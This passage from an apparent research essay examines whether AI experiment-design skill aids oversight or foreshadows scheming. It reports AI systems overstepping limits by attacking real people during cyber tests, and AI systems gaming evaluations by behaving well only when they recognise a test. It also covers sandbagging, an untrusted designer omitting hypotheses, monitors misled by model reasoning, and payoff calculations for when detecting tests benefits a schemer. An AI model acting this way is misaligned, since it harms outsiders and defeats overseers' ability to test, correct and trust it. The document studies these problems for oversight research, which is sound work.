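1. The model lists people who might fit. The program asks the model how likely each earlier answer would be for each person, discards anyone who makes an answer too unlikely, and gives the rest equal probability.
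2. The model proposes questions that would split the list roughly in half.
3. For every person and every question, the program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each answer.
4. The program computes each question's expected information gain from these probabilities and asks the question with the highest.
5. After the answer, the program discards the people who no longer fit, asks the model for new ones and repeats the process.

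Choudhury and colleagues illustrate step 4 with made-up numbers. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 on average once the person is known, so the question should give 0.80 bits of information. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is almost as unpredictable, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. But knowing that the person is Hugh Laurie barely helps predict the answer, so 0.88 bits remain and the question gives only 0.01.

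They tested six models on animals, celebrities and things, with 100 targets in each category. The table gives averages calculated from their results, including those for versions of the program with a part missing or changed.

| How the question is chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| The model, prompted directly | 30.3% |
| The model, after writing out its reasoning | 39.5% |
| The model, from a list of candidates like the program's | 38.6% |
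| The program, keeping people who contradict earlier answers | 26.8% |
| The program, using only how unpredictable the answer is | 57.6% |
| The program, with the full calculation | 70.7% |

The average gain over direct prompting is therefore about 40 percentage points. (The paper's own summary gives 37.4, perhaps because it also counts games in which a different model answered the questions.)

The third row is the most useful for measuring design skill. There the model used the same methods for generating hypotheses and questions as the full program and only had to pick the most informative question, yet it won far fewer games than the full program. The numbers needed for a better choice came from the model itself, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result. The model may have been unable to combine dozens of probabilities without doing the arithmetic explicitly.

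The calculation works poorly if the beliefs that go into it are wrong. Without the check against earlier answers, the program did slightly worse than direct prompting, because the models kept listing people those answers had ruled out.

All six models are now old, and reasoning models may do more of this work unaided. But the gap hasn't obviously closed. Igoe and colleagues found that, on biological data, choices made by calculation beat those Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made when prompted, though the calculation relied on a specially trained classifier.

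### Moving more of the work into the program

In BED-LLM, every probability comes from the language model. Later systems leave less of this work to the model. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each hypothesis as an English sentence and as a short piece of Python. Running the code shows what the hypothesis predicts, so the model no longer has to judge whether an observation fits. The model also proposes experiments, while the program updates the probabilities and computes the information gain.

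The system was built to imitate human learning, mainly with GPT-4, so most of the results concern how closely it matches people's answers. The comparison with direct prompting comes from a shopping task, in which an assistant asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. The system started with a fixed list of products and used the model's probabilities for the answers. It asked more informative questions than the model did when given a plain prompt or told to think first, and it was more likely to find the product. Part of its lead on information gain comes from being designed to maximise that quantity.

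The system in *Model Discovery Agent* uses GPT-5.6 Luna only to propose equations when the existing ones fit badly. The program fits the unknown constants, weighs the equations against each other and runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most. In simulated chemical reactions, the system predicted new results more accurately than GPT-5.6 Luna did when the model chose the experiments and made the predictions itself. The paper also reports pass rates of 78.4% for the system and 15.8% for a rival agent, but these don't measure the gain over prompting the model directly.

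Two other comparisons in the paper show where the gain comes from. When the program analysed the results, the experiments it had chosen led to prediction errors about two thirds lower than random experiments did after 15 observations. But when GPT-5.6 Luna predicted directly from the data, it did slightly better with its own experiments than with the program's. Experiments that distinguish between two equations are of little use to a model that predicts without writing the equations down. A tester who scores experiment design by the model's final predictions could therefore rate the better experiments as worse.

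Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, divide the work in a similar way, with Claude Opus 5.5 proposing the equations. Their program chooses experiments by how much information each should give about both the form of the equation and its constants. It had a lower final error than direct prompting on all four benchmarks they tried, including BoxingGym and NewtonBench. On three of the four, they anonymised the variables and withheld the task description. This tests learning from data more cleanly, but it also removes background knowledge that Opus 5.5 would ordinarily have.

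Their most precise figure, a 4.7-fold reduction in error, does not measure how well a model chooses experiments, because every method in that comparison received the same 20 randomly chosen observations. Each method also received the same 12 candidate equations, one of them correct. The error was 61% of direct prediction's error when Opus 5.5 picked an equation and estimated its constants, 37% when the program estimated the constants, and 21% when the program also picked the equation. But on two of the benchmarks, Opus 5.5 identified the correct equation more often than the program did, by 90% to 79% on NewtonBench.

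### When no experiment could have worked

A low score can also come from a task that nobody could solve. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a system built to detect this. Language models propose hypotheses and experiments, and a separate program without a language model works out what those experiments could reveal.

One of their examples is a drug taken by mouth. If 60% of the dose reaches the blood and spreads through 30 litres, the concentration is the same as if 30% reached it and spread through 15 litres. Taking more blood samples can't distinguish the two cases, but injecting the drug into a vein can, because the whole dose then reaches the blood.

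The program finds such cases by computing how much a small change in each unknown quantity would alter each prediction. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine the quantities involved. The program then checks whether this holds for every experiment of the same kind. It returns one of three verdicts: the data are sufficient and the agent hasn't found the answer, a better experiment of the same kind would help, or the agent needs a different kind of experiment.

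Shetty and Braga-Neto applied this idea to DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of invented physical worlds. In two of its 11 public worlds, the marking scheme rewards naming a particular mathematical operator instead of a power law, even though both produce identical forces in every experiment the agent can run. Models that predicted the motion accurately failed the explanation test in all 15 cases in those two worlds, compared with 5 of 9 cases in worlds without this problem. Some failures on the benchmark are therefore not evidence about the models' skill.

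LLM-IDEA doesn't improve on direct prompting. In its main experiment, agents reached a given depth of discovery in 8 of 8 runs, compared with 1 of 8 in the other condition. But the first group also saw data from more systems, had a tool for fitting equations and read a prompt saying that the bodies had a hidden property. In a small live test, a language model choosing between two kinds of experiment picked the useful one in three of five calls.

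### Whose score it is

When a program computes the information gain for a model, the score measures the model and the program together. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, found the animal in 63% of games with one such program, BED-LLM, and in 8% without it. Its score with BED-LLM was higher than GPT-4o's score without it, so a ranking that mixed aided and unaided scores would not show which model is better.

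Replacing one part at a time shows how much each contributes. With the same program, GPT-4o scored 30 points more than Llama-3.1-8B on animals, so that difference is due to the models. In the chemistry experiments of *Model Discovery Agent*, the program started with nine textbook equations. Without any language model, it passed every run in the nine worlds that those equations describe, so those successes can't be credited to the model. Letting GPT-5.6 Luna propose more equations raised the pass rate across all 57 worlds by 33 percentage points.

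The answer also depends on who could supply the program. BED-LLM's method is public, and a capable coding agent could probably write something like it. A tester can check this by giving the agent a coding tool and no instructions about information gain. If the agent writes and uses the calculation, it makes sense to count the result as the model's own skill. If it uses the calculation only when somebody else provides it, the score measures what people can do with the model when they add that calculation. That still matters for judging danger, but it is no reason to expect the model to choose well on its own.

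### Fine-tuning as a check

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a set of examples. Here each example would be a problem from a simulated world, paired with the best available test. A model that already knows how to find good tests should need few examples before it does so reliably, whether it had been failing to use the skill or holding it back. A model without the skill should improve slowly and mostly on problems like the ones it has seen. The tester should plot the score against the number of examples, and also measure the score in worlds whose rules differ from those in the examples.

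Training can also teach the skill, which would make a model that never had it look like one that was hiding it. One precaution is to train a weaker model that is unlikely to have the skill on the same examples and measure how much it improves. Another is to train a second copy of the original model on randomly chosen tests. If that copy improves too, the gain came from practice with the format.

In Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, fine-tuning helped the Qwen3 models about as much as a prompt did, so the training may mostly have led them to use, without prompting, a strategy they already had.

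Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for tests that it tries, so it can't reinforce good tests that the model never tries. Training the model on examples of correct choices avoids this problem. Even then, a failure to improve doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because there may be too few examples or the training settings may be poor.

A program like BED-LLM picks the test instead of the model, which makes it harder for the model to underperform on purpose in some ways. The model could still state false probabilities or leave out the right hypothesis. In a simulated world, the tester can check the model's probabilities against the true ones. A gap between the test a model's probabilities favor and the test it chooses isn't by itself evidence of bad intent, since the ordinary models in BED-LLM also showed a large gap.

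### Two scores for two decisions

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model for oversight should use a lower bound on the ordinary performance that users can expect. It would be a mistake to count on 93% from GPT-4o if nobody will run the program. Relying on a test score also means assuming that the model tries as hard in real investigations as in tests.

Judging whether a model is dangerous requires an upper bound on its ability. The best score found by varying tools, prompts and training can serve as a rough upper bound, but only if the search was thorough. Even then, it is wise to leave a margin above that score, because another team might soon find a better method.

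A report can set the two side by side. The last row uses GPT-4o's results on animals.

| | Ordinary performance | Best performance found |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to rely on the model for oversight | How dangerous the skill could be |
| Prompts | Several that users would plausibly write | The best of many, tried first on separate problems |
| Tools and programs | Those planned for real use | Anything that helps, including computed information gain |
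| Training | The model as released | Fine-tuning on good choices |
| Computation | The amount planned for real use | A large amount, with the score at several levels |
| Holding back | Result of changing the stated consequences | The same, plus the fine-tuning curve |
| Figure to act on | Lower end of the 95% range | Upper end of the 95% range, plus a margin |
| Example | 45% (range 35–55%) | 93% (range 88–98%), no fine-tuning tried |

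Both columns should use the same problems and include scores for random choice and the best known policy. Choosing the best prompt on a separate set of problems keeps luck from inflating its score.

In the example, the person relying on GPT-4o alone should plan for 35%, and the person judging danger should assume at least 98%. The missing fine-tuning result matters little here because the score is already close to the maximum. It could matter a lot for the category of things, where GPT-4o reached only 64% with the program.

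## Whether the skill helps people oversee AI systems

A high score for design skill is good news for oversight only if oversight needs the kind of test that the score measures. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Oversight often turns on rival explanations of the same behaviour.
2. Tests that can decide between the explanations are scarce.
3. AI systems can supply such tests.
4. People can check a proposed test more easily than they can invent one.

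The first premise has the best evidence. The third has the least, mostly because researchers have measured neighbouring skills instead.

### A mistake or something worse

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43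 runs.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". Perhaps it took them for characters in the simulation, in which case the testers should mark the limits of their exercises more clearly. Or perhaps it would have attacked real people anyway, in which case Anthropic needs to change the model. In August, the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

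Anthropic had already explained some similar incidents of its own, and had to retract the explanation. Claude models had attacked real systems during its cybersecurity tests, in some cases while calling the internet a simulation, so in July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The transcripts fitted both this account and the one that replaced it, until Anthropic ran tests that could separate them by replaying the transcripts with edits. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the company should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

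Some oversight works without explaining why a model behaved as it did. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, and its newer monitors block such attacks regardless of their cause. The explanation matters when a developer has to change the model or decide how far to trust it without those barriers.

### What the replays could rule out

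UK AISI replayed its own incident with altered information. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers summarised the session up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 what attacking would do.

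They wrote 16 edits, including separate statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people. They tested the edits in random sets of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16, rather than one at a time, with 25 runs at each set size.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. If it had attacked because of a false belief about the maintainer, it should have attacked less often as its answers changed, so the result is strong evidence that the attack wasn't an honest mistake.

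The model may instead have hardly used the summary, which would make the edits irrelevant. But when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", only 3 of 25 runs continued, so the model could act on what the summary contained. In that section, they stated that the targets were real and out of scope, and ordered the model to leave them alone and undo its earlier actions. The other edits had already covered the first two points, so the order is probably why most runs stopped. A model that obeys orders but has no concern for the maintainer would also have stopped.

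The random sets show how the amount of evidence affected behaviour, but not which fact mattered. This matters little for Mythos 5, since no set had any visible effect, but more for models whose attack rate fell. The researchers also replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" from the original summary in every version. The attacks continued, so those words weren't necessary, but without a version that kept them, nobody measured how much they contributed to the attacks.

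In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into a fictional company's system, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked it instead. Anthropic replayed the incident with single facts changed. The table shows how often the model acted against the real company in the replays.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the company | Explanation the result counts against |
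|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – |
| Registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | It attacked because it took the company for an invention |
| Banner on the company's system saying access is not permitted | 23% | It would attack with or without permission |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | It could not stop once it had begun |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, too few to rule out that the registration record caused a drop of up to 20 points. Still, Opus 4.7 already said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, so there was little false belief to correct. The banner was the most useful test because it gave information about permission without an order. The operator's note, like the reworded instruction in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, can rule out a drive strong enough to override a clear order, but not a weaker drive.

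Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident needed more than two explanations. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model committed to this plan. Signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. That result alone would suggest the model was indifferent to whether the target was real. But when the researchers added one line saying the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it stopped using that route altogether, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

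The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns came in between. Neither the hypothesis that the model was mistaken nor the hypothesis that it didn't care predicts this pattern. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. The tests were useful here because they gave the investigators a new hypothesis to consider.

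Another of its experiments is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident by itself, and the copies read 79% of the results as coming from real systems. The model in the incident had clearly done so for about 1%. This rules out an inability to recognise the evidence. But the copies lacked the earlier context, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether the results came from real systems, whereas it counted only spontaneous remarks in the incident.

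### Why such tests are scarce

UK AISI wrote in November 2025 that evaluations for signs of misalignment were "still nascent" and were a much harder scientific problem than capability tests. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in those incidents.

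In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), most of them at UK AISI, criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that too much of the scheming research relied on striking anecdotes, often without a control condition, and described models in terms of human motives before ruling out simpler explanations.

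One sound example is enough to show what a model *can* do, but not why the model did it or how often it would. To answer those questions, researchers can add controls, as the replays above did, and check whether a single run was typical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised a real company and broke off its attack, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

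A lack of ideas only partly explains the scarcity. The edits in these studies are simple once someone has the transcript and can rerun the model, but getting that access took an agreement between UK AISI and Anthropic that let a few researchers at each read the unredacted transcripts. The number of transcripts is another obstacle. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. An AI system that designs excellent tests would ease the shortage of ideas and, to some extent, of researchers' time, but it can't test a model whose transcripts it isn't allowed to see.

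### An agent that recognises the test

Adding a control doesn't help if the agent recognises both conditions as tests. In the deleted-file case, the two hypotheses so far are that the agent misread the instruction (H1) or knowingly disregarded it (H2). A third is that the agent disregarded the instruction in real use but follows it in the reworded task because it recognises that task as a test (H3).

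Suppose the priors for H1, H2 and H3 are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. As before, the agent deletes the file in a reworded rerun with probability 0.1 under H1 and 0.9 under H2. The probability under H3 is also 0.1. A rerun is clean if the file survives.

| Clean reruns | H1: misread | H2: defiant | H3: defiant, but behaves in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
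| 3 | 81.7% | 0.1% | 18.2% |
| No limit | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% |

Every clean rerun multiplies the weights of both H1 and H3 by 0.9, so the odds between them stay at 4.5 to 1. The probability of H3 rises at first, because H3 gets a share of the probability that H2 loses.

This can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, a developer should rely on the simple filter only if the probability of defiance is below one in six. H3 is a form of defiance, and at 18.2% it is above that line, so the developer should install the stronger safeguard however many clean reruns come in. The rerun is therefore worth nothing for this decision, although its expected information gain is 0.526 bits, almost the same as without H3. (The conclusion depends on the prior. If H3 had started at 5%, clean reruns would leave it just under 10%, and the filter would be the better choice.)

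To separate H1 from H3, the investigator has to change whether the agent thinks the situation is a test. The batch with the original wording may separate the hypotheses by luck. If the copied folder reveals the test, H3 predicts that the file survives under the original wording too, while H1 predicts more deletions. If the new wording reveals the test, both hypotheses predict deletions under the original wording, so the batch won't separate them.

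A better test puts the full path into the instruction in some ordinary working sessions, chosen at random, with the files backed up and the users' consent. Under H1 the agent should nearly always keep the file, but under H3 it should delete it whenever it doesn't suspect a test. The quality of the test therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent mistakes it for real work. Suppose that under H3 the agent recognizes the test 30% of the time. It then deletes the file with probability 0.66, and two sessions in which it keeps the file reduce the probability of H3 from 18% to 3%. If it recognizes the test 95% of the time, two such sessions reduce the probability only to 17%.

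The investigator could instead tell the agent in half the runs that it is being tested. A lower deletion rate in those runs would favour H3, but an honest agent might also read more carefully when it knows someone is checking. Equal rates wouldn't rule out H3, since the agent may have recognised all the runs as tests.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a scheming model has reason to behave well whenever it thinks people are watching, so a schemer and an aligned model would behave in roughly the same way in training. One of his suggestions for empirical work is to study the ingredients of scheming separately, such as a model's awareness of its situation and whether its goals reach beyond the current training episode. He also discusses traps, which offer a model an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed. A trap can distinguish a schemer from an aligned model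 only if the model believes the chance is real.

UK AISI encountered H3 in practice. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or fewer. Either Anthropic had trained the behaviour out of the later models, or they behaved well because they suspected an alignment test. The later models did raise that suspicion much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute the drop to better alignment.

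XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement with Anthropic, which thinks improved training may have contributed, but both causes could be at work. Anthropic's evidence for training is that adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, though a model might recognise that evaluation too. Settling the matter would take scenarios that these models can't tell from real work, or that vary the signs of testing while leaving the temptation unchanged. More runs of the same 100 scenarios wouldn't help, for the same reason that more clean reruns don't.

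### How much of this work AI does now

AI systems already do much of the work of oversight. In UK AISI's study, Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment and classified every outcome. It also judged whether what Mythos 5 saw during its attacks was evidence that the maintainer belonged to the exercise. For each result, it was prompted to ask how much more probable the result would be if there were such a connection than if there weren't (the likelihood ratio). It found evidence against a connection in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for it in only one, although Mythos 5 had become more confident of the connection over time.

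The researchers still did most of the design. They chose the hypotheses and wrote the edits, basing some of them on excuses Mythos 5 had given when questioned. Anthropic's CHIVE system, which edits prompts to find out what causes a behaviour, handles more of the process, but its thousands of investigations don't show how good its chosen edits were compared with the alternatives.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) reports the strongest result for AI as a safety researcher. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is very good news for fixing those failures, but weaker evidence of skill at designing experiments. When a failure has a score, an agent can try many remedies and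 keep the one that lowers the score most, without finding out why the failure occurred or why the remedy worked. The investigator of the deleted file has no such score, because a surviving file is consistent with both H1 and H3.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgement more directly. Models chose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Someone who guessed would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and 60% was the highest of several models' scores, so luck may explain part of it. Sarah Wang's rerun in November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found two newer models near chance and one below it.

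These scores are poor, but they don't measure design skill. An expert may prefer a proposal because its subject is important, its plan is feasible or its idea is new, even if it contains no test that separates two hypotheses. The labels are also opinions about research that nobody carried out for the comparison. And choosing between two finished proposals doesn't require inventing either. A model could do badly on *TASTE* and still be good at working out which edit to a transcript would distinguish defiance from a misreading, or it could do well on *TASTE* and be bad at this.

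So the evidence for the third premise covers running tests, fixing failures that have a score, and judging proposals. Nobody has reported how well current models choose tests to explain another model's behaviour in cases where the researchers already know the right explanation. Researchers could measure this using models with implanted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*. For example, they could train two models to delete the wrong file equally often, one because it misreads instructions and the other because it ignores them, then give an agent a fixed budget to work out which is which.

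### What people can check

Some flaws in a proposed test are easy to find. If the designer states how probable each outcome is under each hypothesis, a reviewer can see at once whether the probabilities differ. A reviewer can also compare two prompts and notice that more than one thing has changed. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment had this flaw, and finding it took less work than inventing the experiment.

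Checking the probabilities themselves is harder. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the exercise's designers, because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this argument invalid, since a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Their objection implies a likelihood ratio of about 1, but the true ratio depends on how many real hobby projects contain such a file. If a third of them did and every planted project did, the file would provide 1.6 bits of evidence that the maintainer was planted, though this might still be far too little to outweigh the prior. Few reviewers would look up the real rate, which they would need to check the ratio.

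A missing hypothesis is the hardest flaw to notice. The reworded rerun looks like an excellent experiment to anyone who hasn't thought of H3. To find the missing hypothesis, a reviewer has to ask what else would produce a clean result, which is much the same work as inventing the test. *TASTE* also gives reason for caution, since even humans matched the experts' labels in only about three quarters of the pairs. The fourth premise therefore holds for badly controlled tests but mostly fails for incomplete lists of hypotheses.

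### Relying on an untrusted designer

This gap matters more if the designer has a reason to exploit it. A model acting to protect another model, or a copy of itself, could do so without lying. It could propose the reworded rerun, state the correct probabilities for H1 and H2, and leave out H3. Every number a reviewer checked would be right, but a defiant agent that behaves when it recognises a test would pass.

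There is little evidence that models deliberately sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of such research. Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with it, which is also an obstacle. These models are now old, and this kind of test can miss sabotage that looks like an honest error, such as omitting a hypothesis.

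Biased judgement is the better-documented danger. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable models from the same developer, so greater ability was no protection. The researchers also had models investigate for themselves, over several turns, whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly concluded the opposite. (The investigation took place in a simulation, so it isn't clear what a careful investigator should have concluded.)

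A second model used as a check can fail in the same way. Anthropic found that the monitors it uses to review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. Reviewers, whether human or AI, are less likely to be misled if they judge a proposed test before reading the designer's arguments for it.

The most useful precaution is to try the test on a case with a known answer. The developer trains a copy of the agent to ignore instructions in ordinary sessions and behave in obvious tests, then runs the proposed test on it. If the copy passes 20 times out of 20, a pass by the real agent can't count as evidence against H3. If the copy passes only a third of the time, the developer can use that rate as the likelihood of a pass under H3 instead of guessing. This check works whether the designer is incompetent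 or dishonest, but only for hypotheses that someone has thought to train into a copy. A real agent may also recognise tests by signs that the copy never learned, so the measured rate will tend to make the test look better than it is.

People can also limit a designer's influence in ways that take less work. They can write the list of hypotheses before the model sees the case, take proposals from models by different developers, and pick at random among the tests that pass review. If H3 is on the list from the start, a model that proposes only reworded reruns must at least explain what it expects them to show about H3.

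## Whether the skill is an early sign of scheming ability

The precursor argument starts from the worry that an agent that can work out which test would expose another agent might also work out when people are testing it. A schemer behaves well when it thinks people are watching, so it gains from knowing whether they are. To decide between the rival hypotheses "this is a test" and "this is real use", it would choose observations that should differ between them. Design skill would then be one component of the ability to scheme, and a rising score would be a warning sign for developers before any scheming occurred.

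Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had already described this incentive in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they called it deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a goal of its own but acts as its developers want so that training won't change that goal. Their example is a robot that wants to reach corner B of a grid while its developers train it to reach corner A. It will run five times, and training can change its goal only during the first two runs. The robot reaches B three times if it goes to A on the first two runs, but only once if it goes to B on the first run, because training then changes its goal.

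They gave three conditions for this. The system needs a goal that extends beyond the next training update, some idea of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A system that meets all three has a strong incentive to learn more about what training rewards. The argument is theoretical, though. It explains why such a system would want the information, but not whether training produces such systems or whether they would be good at getting it.

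### What the information is worth

Suppose a schemer faces a situation that is a test with probability 0.5. Misbehaving in real use gains it 1, misbehaving in a test costs it 10 because the developer catches it, and behaving well gives 0 either way. With no further information, misbehaving has an expected payoff of

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5,

so the schemer behaves well. If it knew which situation it was in, it would misbehave only in real use, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.5.

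Imperfect information can be worth much less. The schemer gains from misbehaving only when the probability of real use is above 10/11, or about 91%. The table shows the value of one observation that is equally accurate in tests and in real use.

| Accuracy | Information gain (bits) | Value to the schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.278 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.445 |
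| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

An observation that is right 90% of the time gives as much information as the reworded rerun of the deleted-file task, but the schemer would behave well whatever the observation showed. Moderate skill doesn't help the schemer, while the last few points of accuracy help a lot, so misbehaviour could appear quite suddenly as models steadily improve. This is a reason to measure the skill rather than just wait for the misbehaviour.

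The threshold depends on the payoffs. With a loss of 2 instead of 10, the schemer would need to be only 67% sure. If fewer than one situation in 11 is a test, a schemer with the original payoffs does better by misbehaving without checking whether it is being tested, and ordinary tests will then catch it.

### Looking is also an action

To test whether people are watching, an AI system has to do something its task doesn't require, and overseers may notice. If they notice 5% of the time and respond as they would to misbehaviour, the system's expected loss is 0.5, which equals the value of perfect information and so leaves no net gain.

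A probe is weaker evidence of scheming if honest agents often do similar things. Suppose a schemer would probe in 20% of sessions and an honest agent would do something that looks the same in 2%. Seeing one probe would then multiply the odds of scheming by 10, raising a 1% prior to about 9%. But honest agents often have good reason to check their surroundings. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) studies agents that probe their environment on ordinary tasks to make their beliefs about it more accurate. If honest agents did this in 10% of sessions, a probe would only double the odds.

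Realistic evaluations limit the skill in a different way. If a test produced exactly the observations that real use would, every observation would have the same likelihood under both hypotheses, and the expected information gain of any experiment would be zero, however well it was designed.

Removing the differences takes work. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated habitat whose crew depended on AI agents. Early on, the agents inferred that they were in a simulation from flaws such as sensor timestamps that counted up from zero. After the researchers fixed these flaws, words like "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the agents believed the habitat was real.

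In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated audits still differ from real use. They showed a model one transcript of each and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time. They then had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated step and choose the most realistic version. This raised how often the audit was picked from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Most of the gap remains, and the more realistic audits also drifted away from the behaviour the auditors wanted to test.

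### When the agent can't recognise the tests

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models the problem as a game. A developer tests an agent N times and then decides whether to deploy it. In each test and in deployment, the agent takes a good or a bad action. An aligned agent prefers the good action. In deployment, a misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Either kind gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it.

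If an agent knows which rounds are tests, it will take the good action in those rounds whether it is aligned or scheming, so passing them is no evidence of alignment.

The developer can do better by making tests and deployment look identical and erasing the agent's memory between rounds, which is what the title calls imperfect recall. The agent must then take the good action with the same probability γ every time. If the developer deploys only an agent that passes every test, a misaligned agent's expected payoff is

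γᴺ × [(1 − γ)R − γ],

which is highest when γ = NR ÷ [(N + 1)(R + 1)]. With R = 1 and a single test, the misaligned agent takes the good action 25% of the time and so passes 25% of the time. With five tests it takes the good action 42% of the time but passes all five only 1.3% of the time. Its expected payoff is then about 0.002, compared with 1 for an agent that can tell which rounds are tests.

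Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect and prove that the developer can screen out misaligned agents as reliably as it likes by adding tests. Testing also has a disciplining effect, because an agent that can't tell tests from deployment will sometimes take the good action in deployment too. When the developer and the agent both have enough to gain from deployment, the developer may prefer to deploy a misaligned agent that mostly behaves well.

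Screening still works if the agent gets noisy signals about whether it is in a test, provided the developer commits in advance to the number of tests and the rule for deployment. If the agent is fairly good at recognising tests, the developer may need many more of them. The proof concerns what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, so it doesn't show that a small number, such as twenty, would be enough. It also requires signals that leave the agent some doubt, which an agent skilled at designing experiments could remove.

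### Sorting finished transcripts

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when people are testing it rather than using it for real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by giving 12 models 746 finished transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score is the share of answers that were "evaluation". The results use AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random one from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

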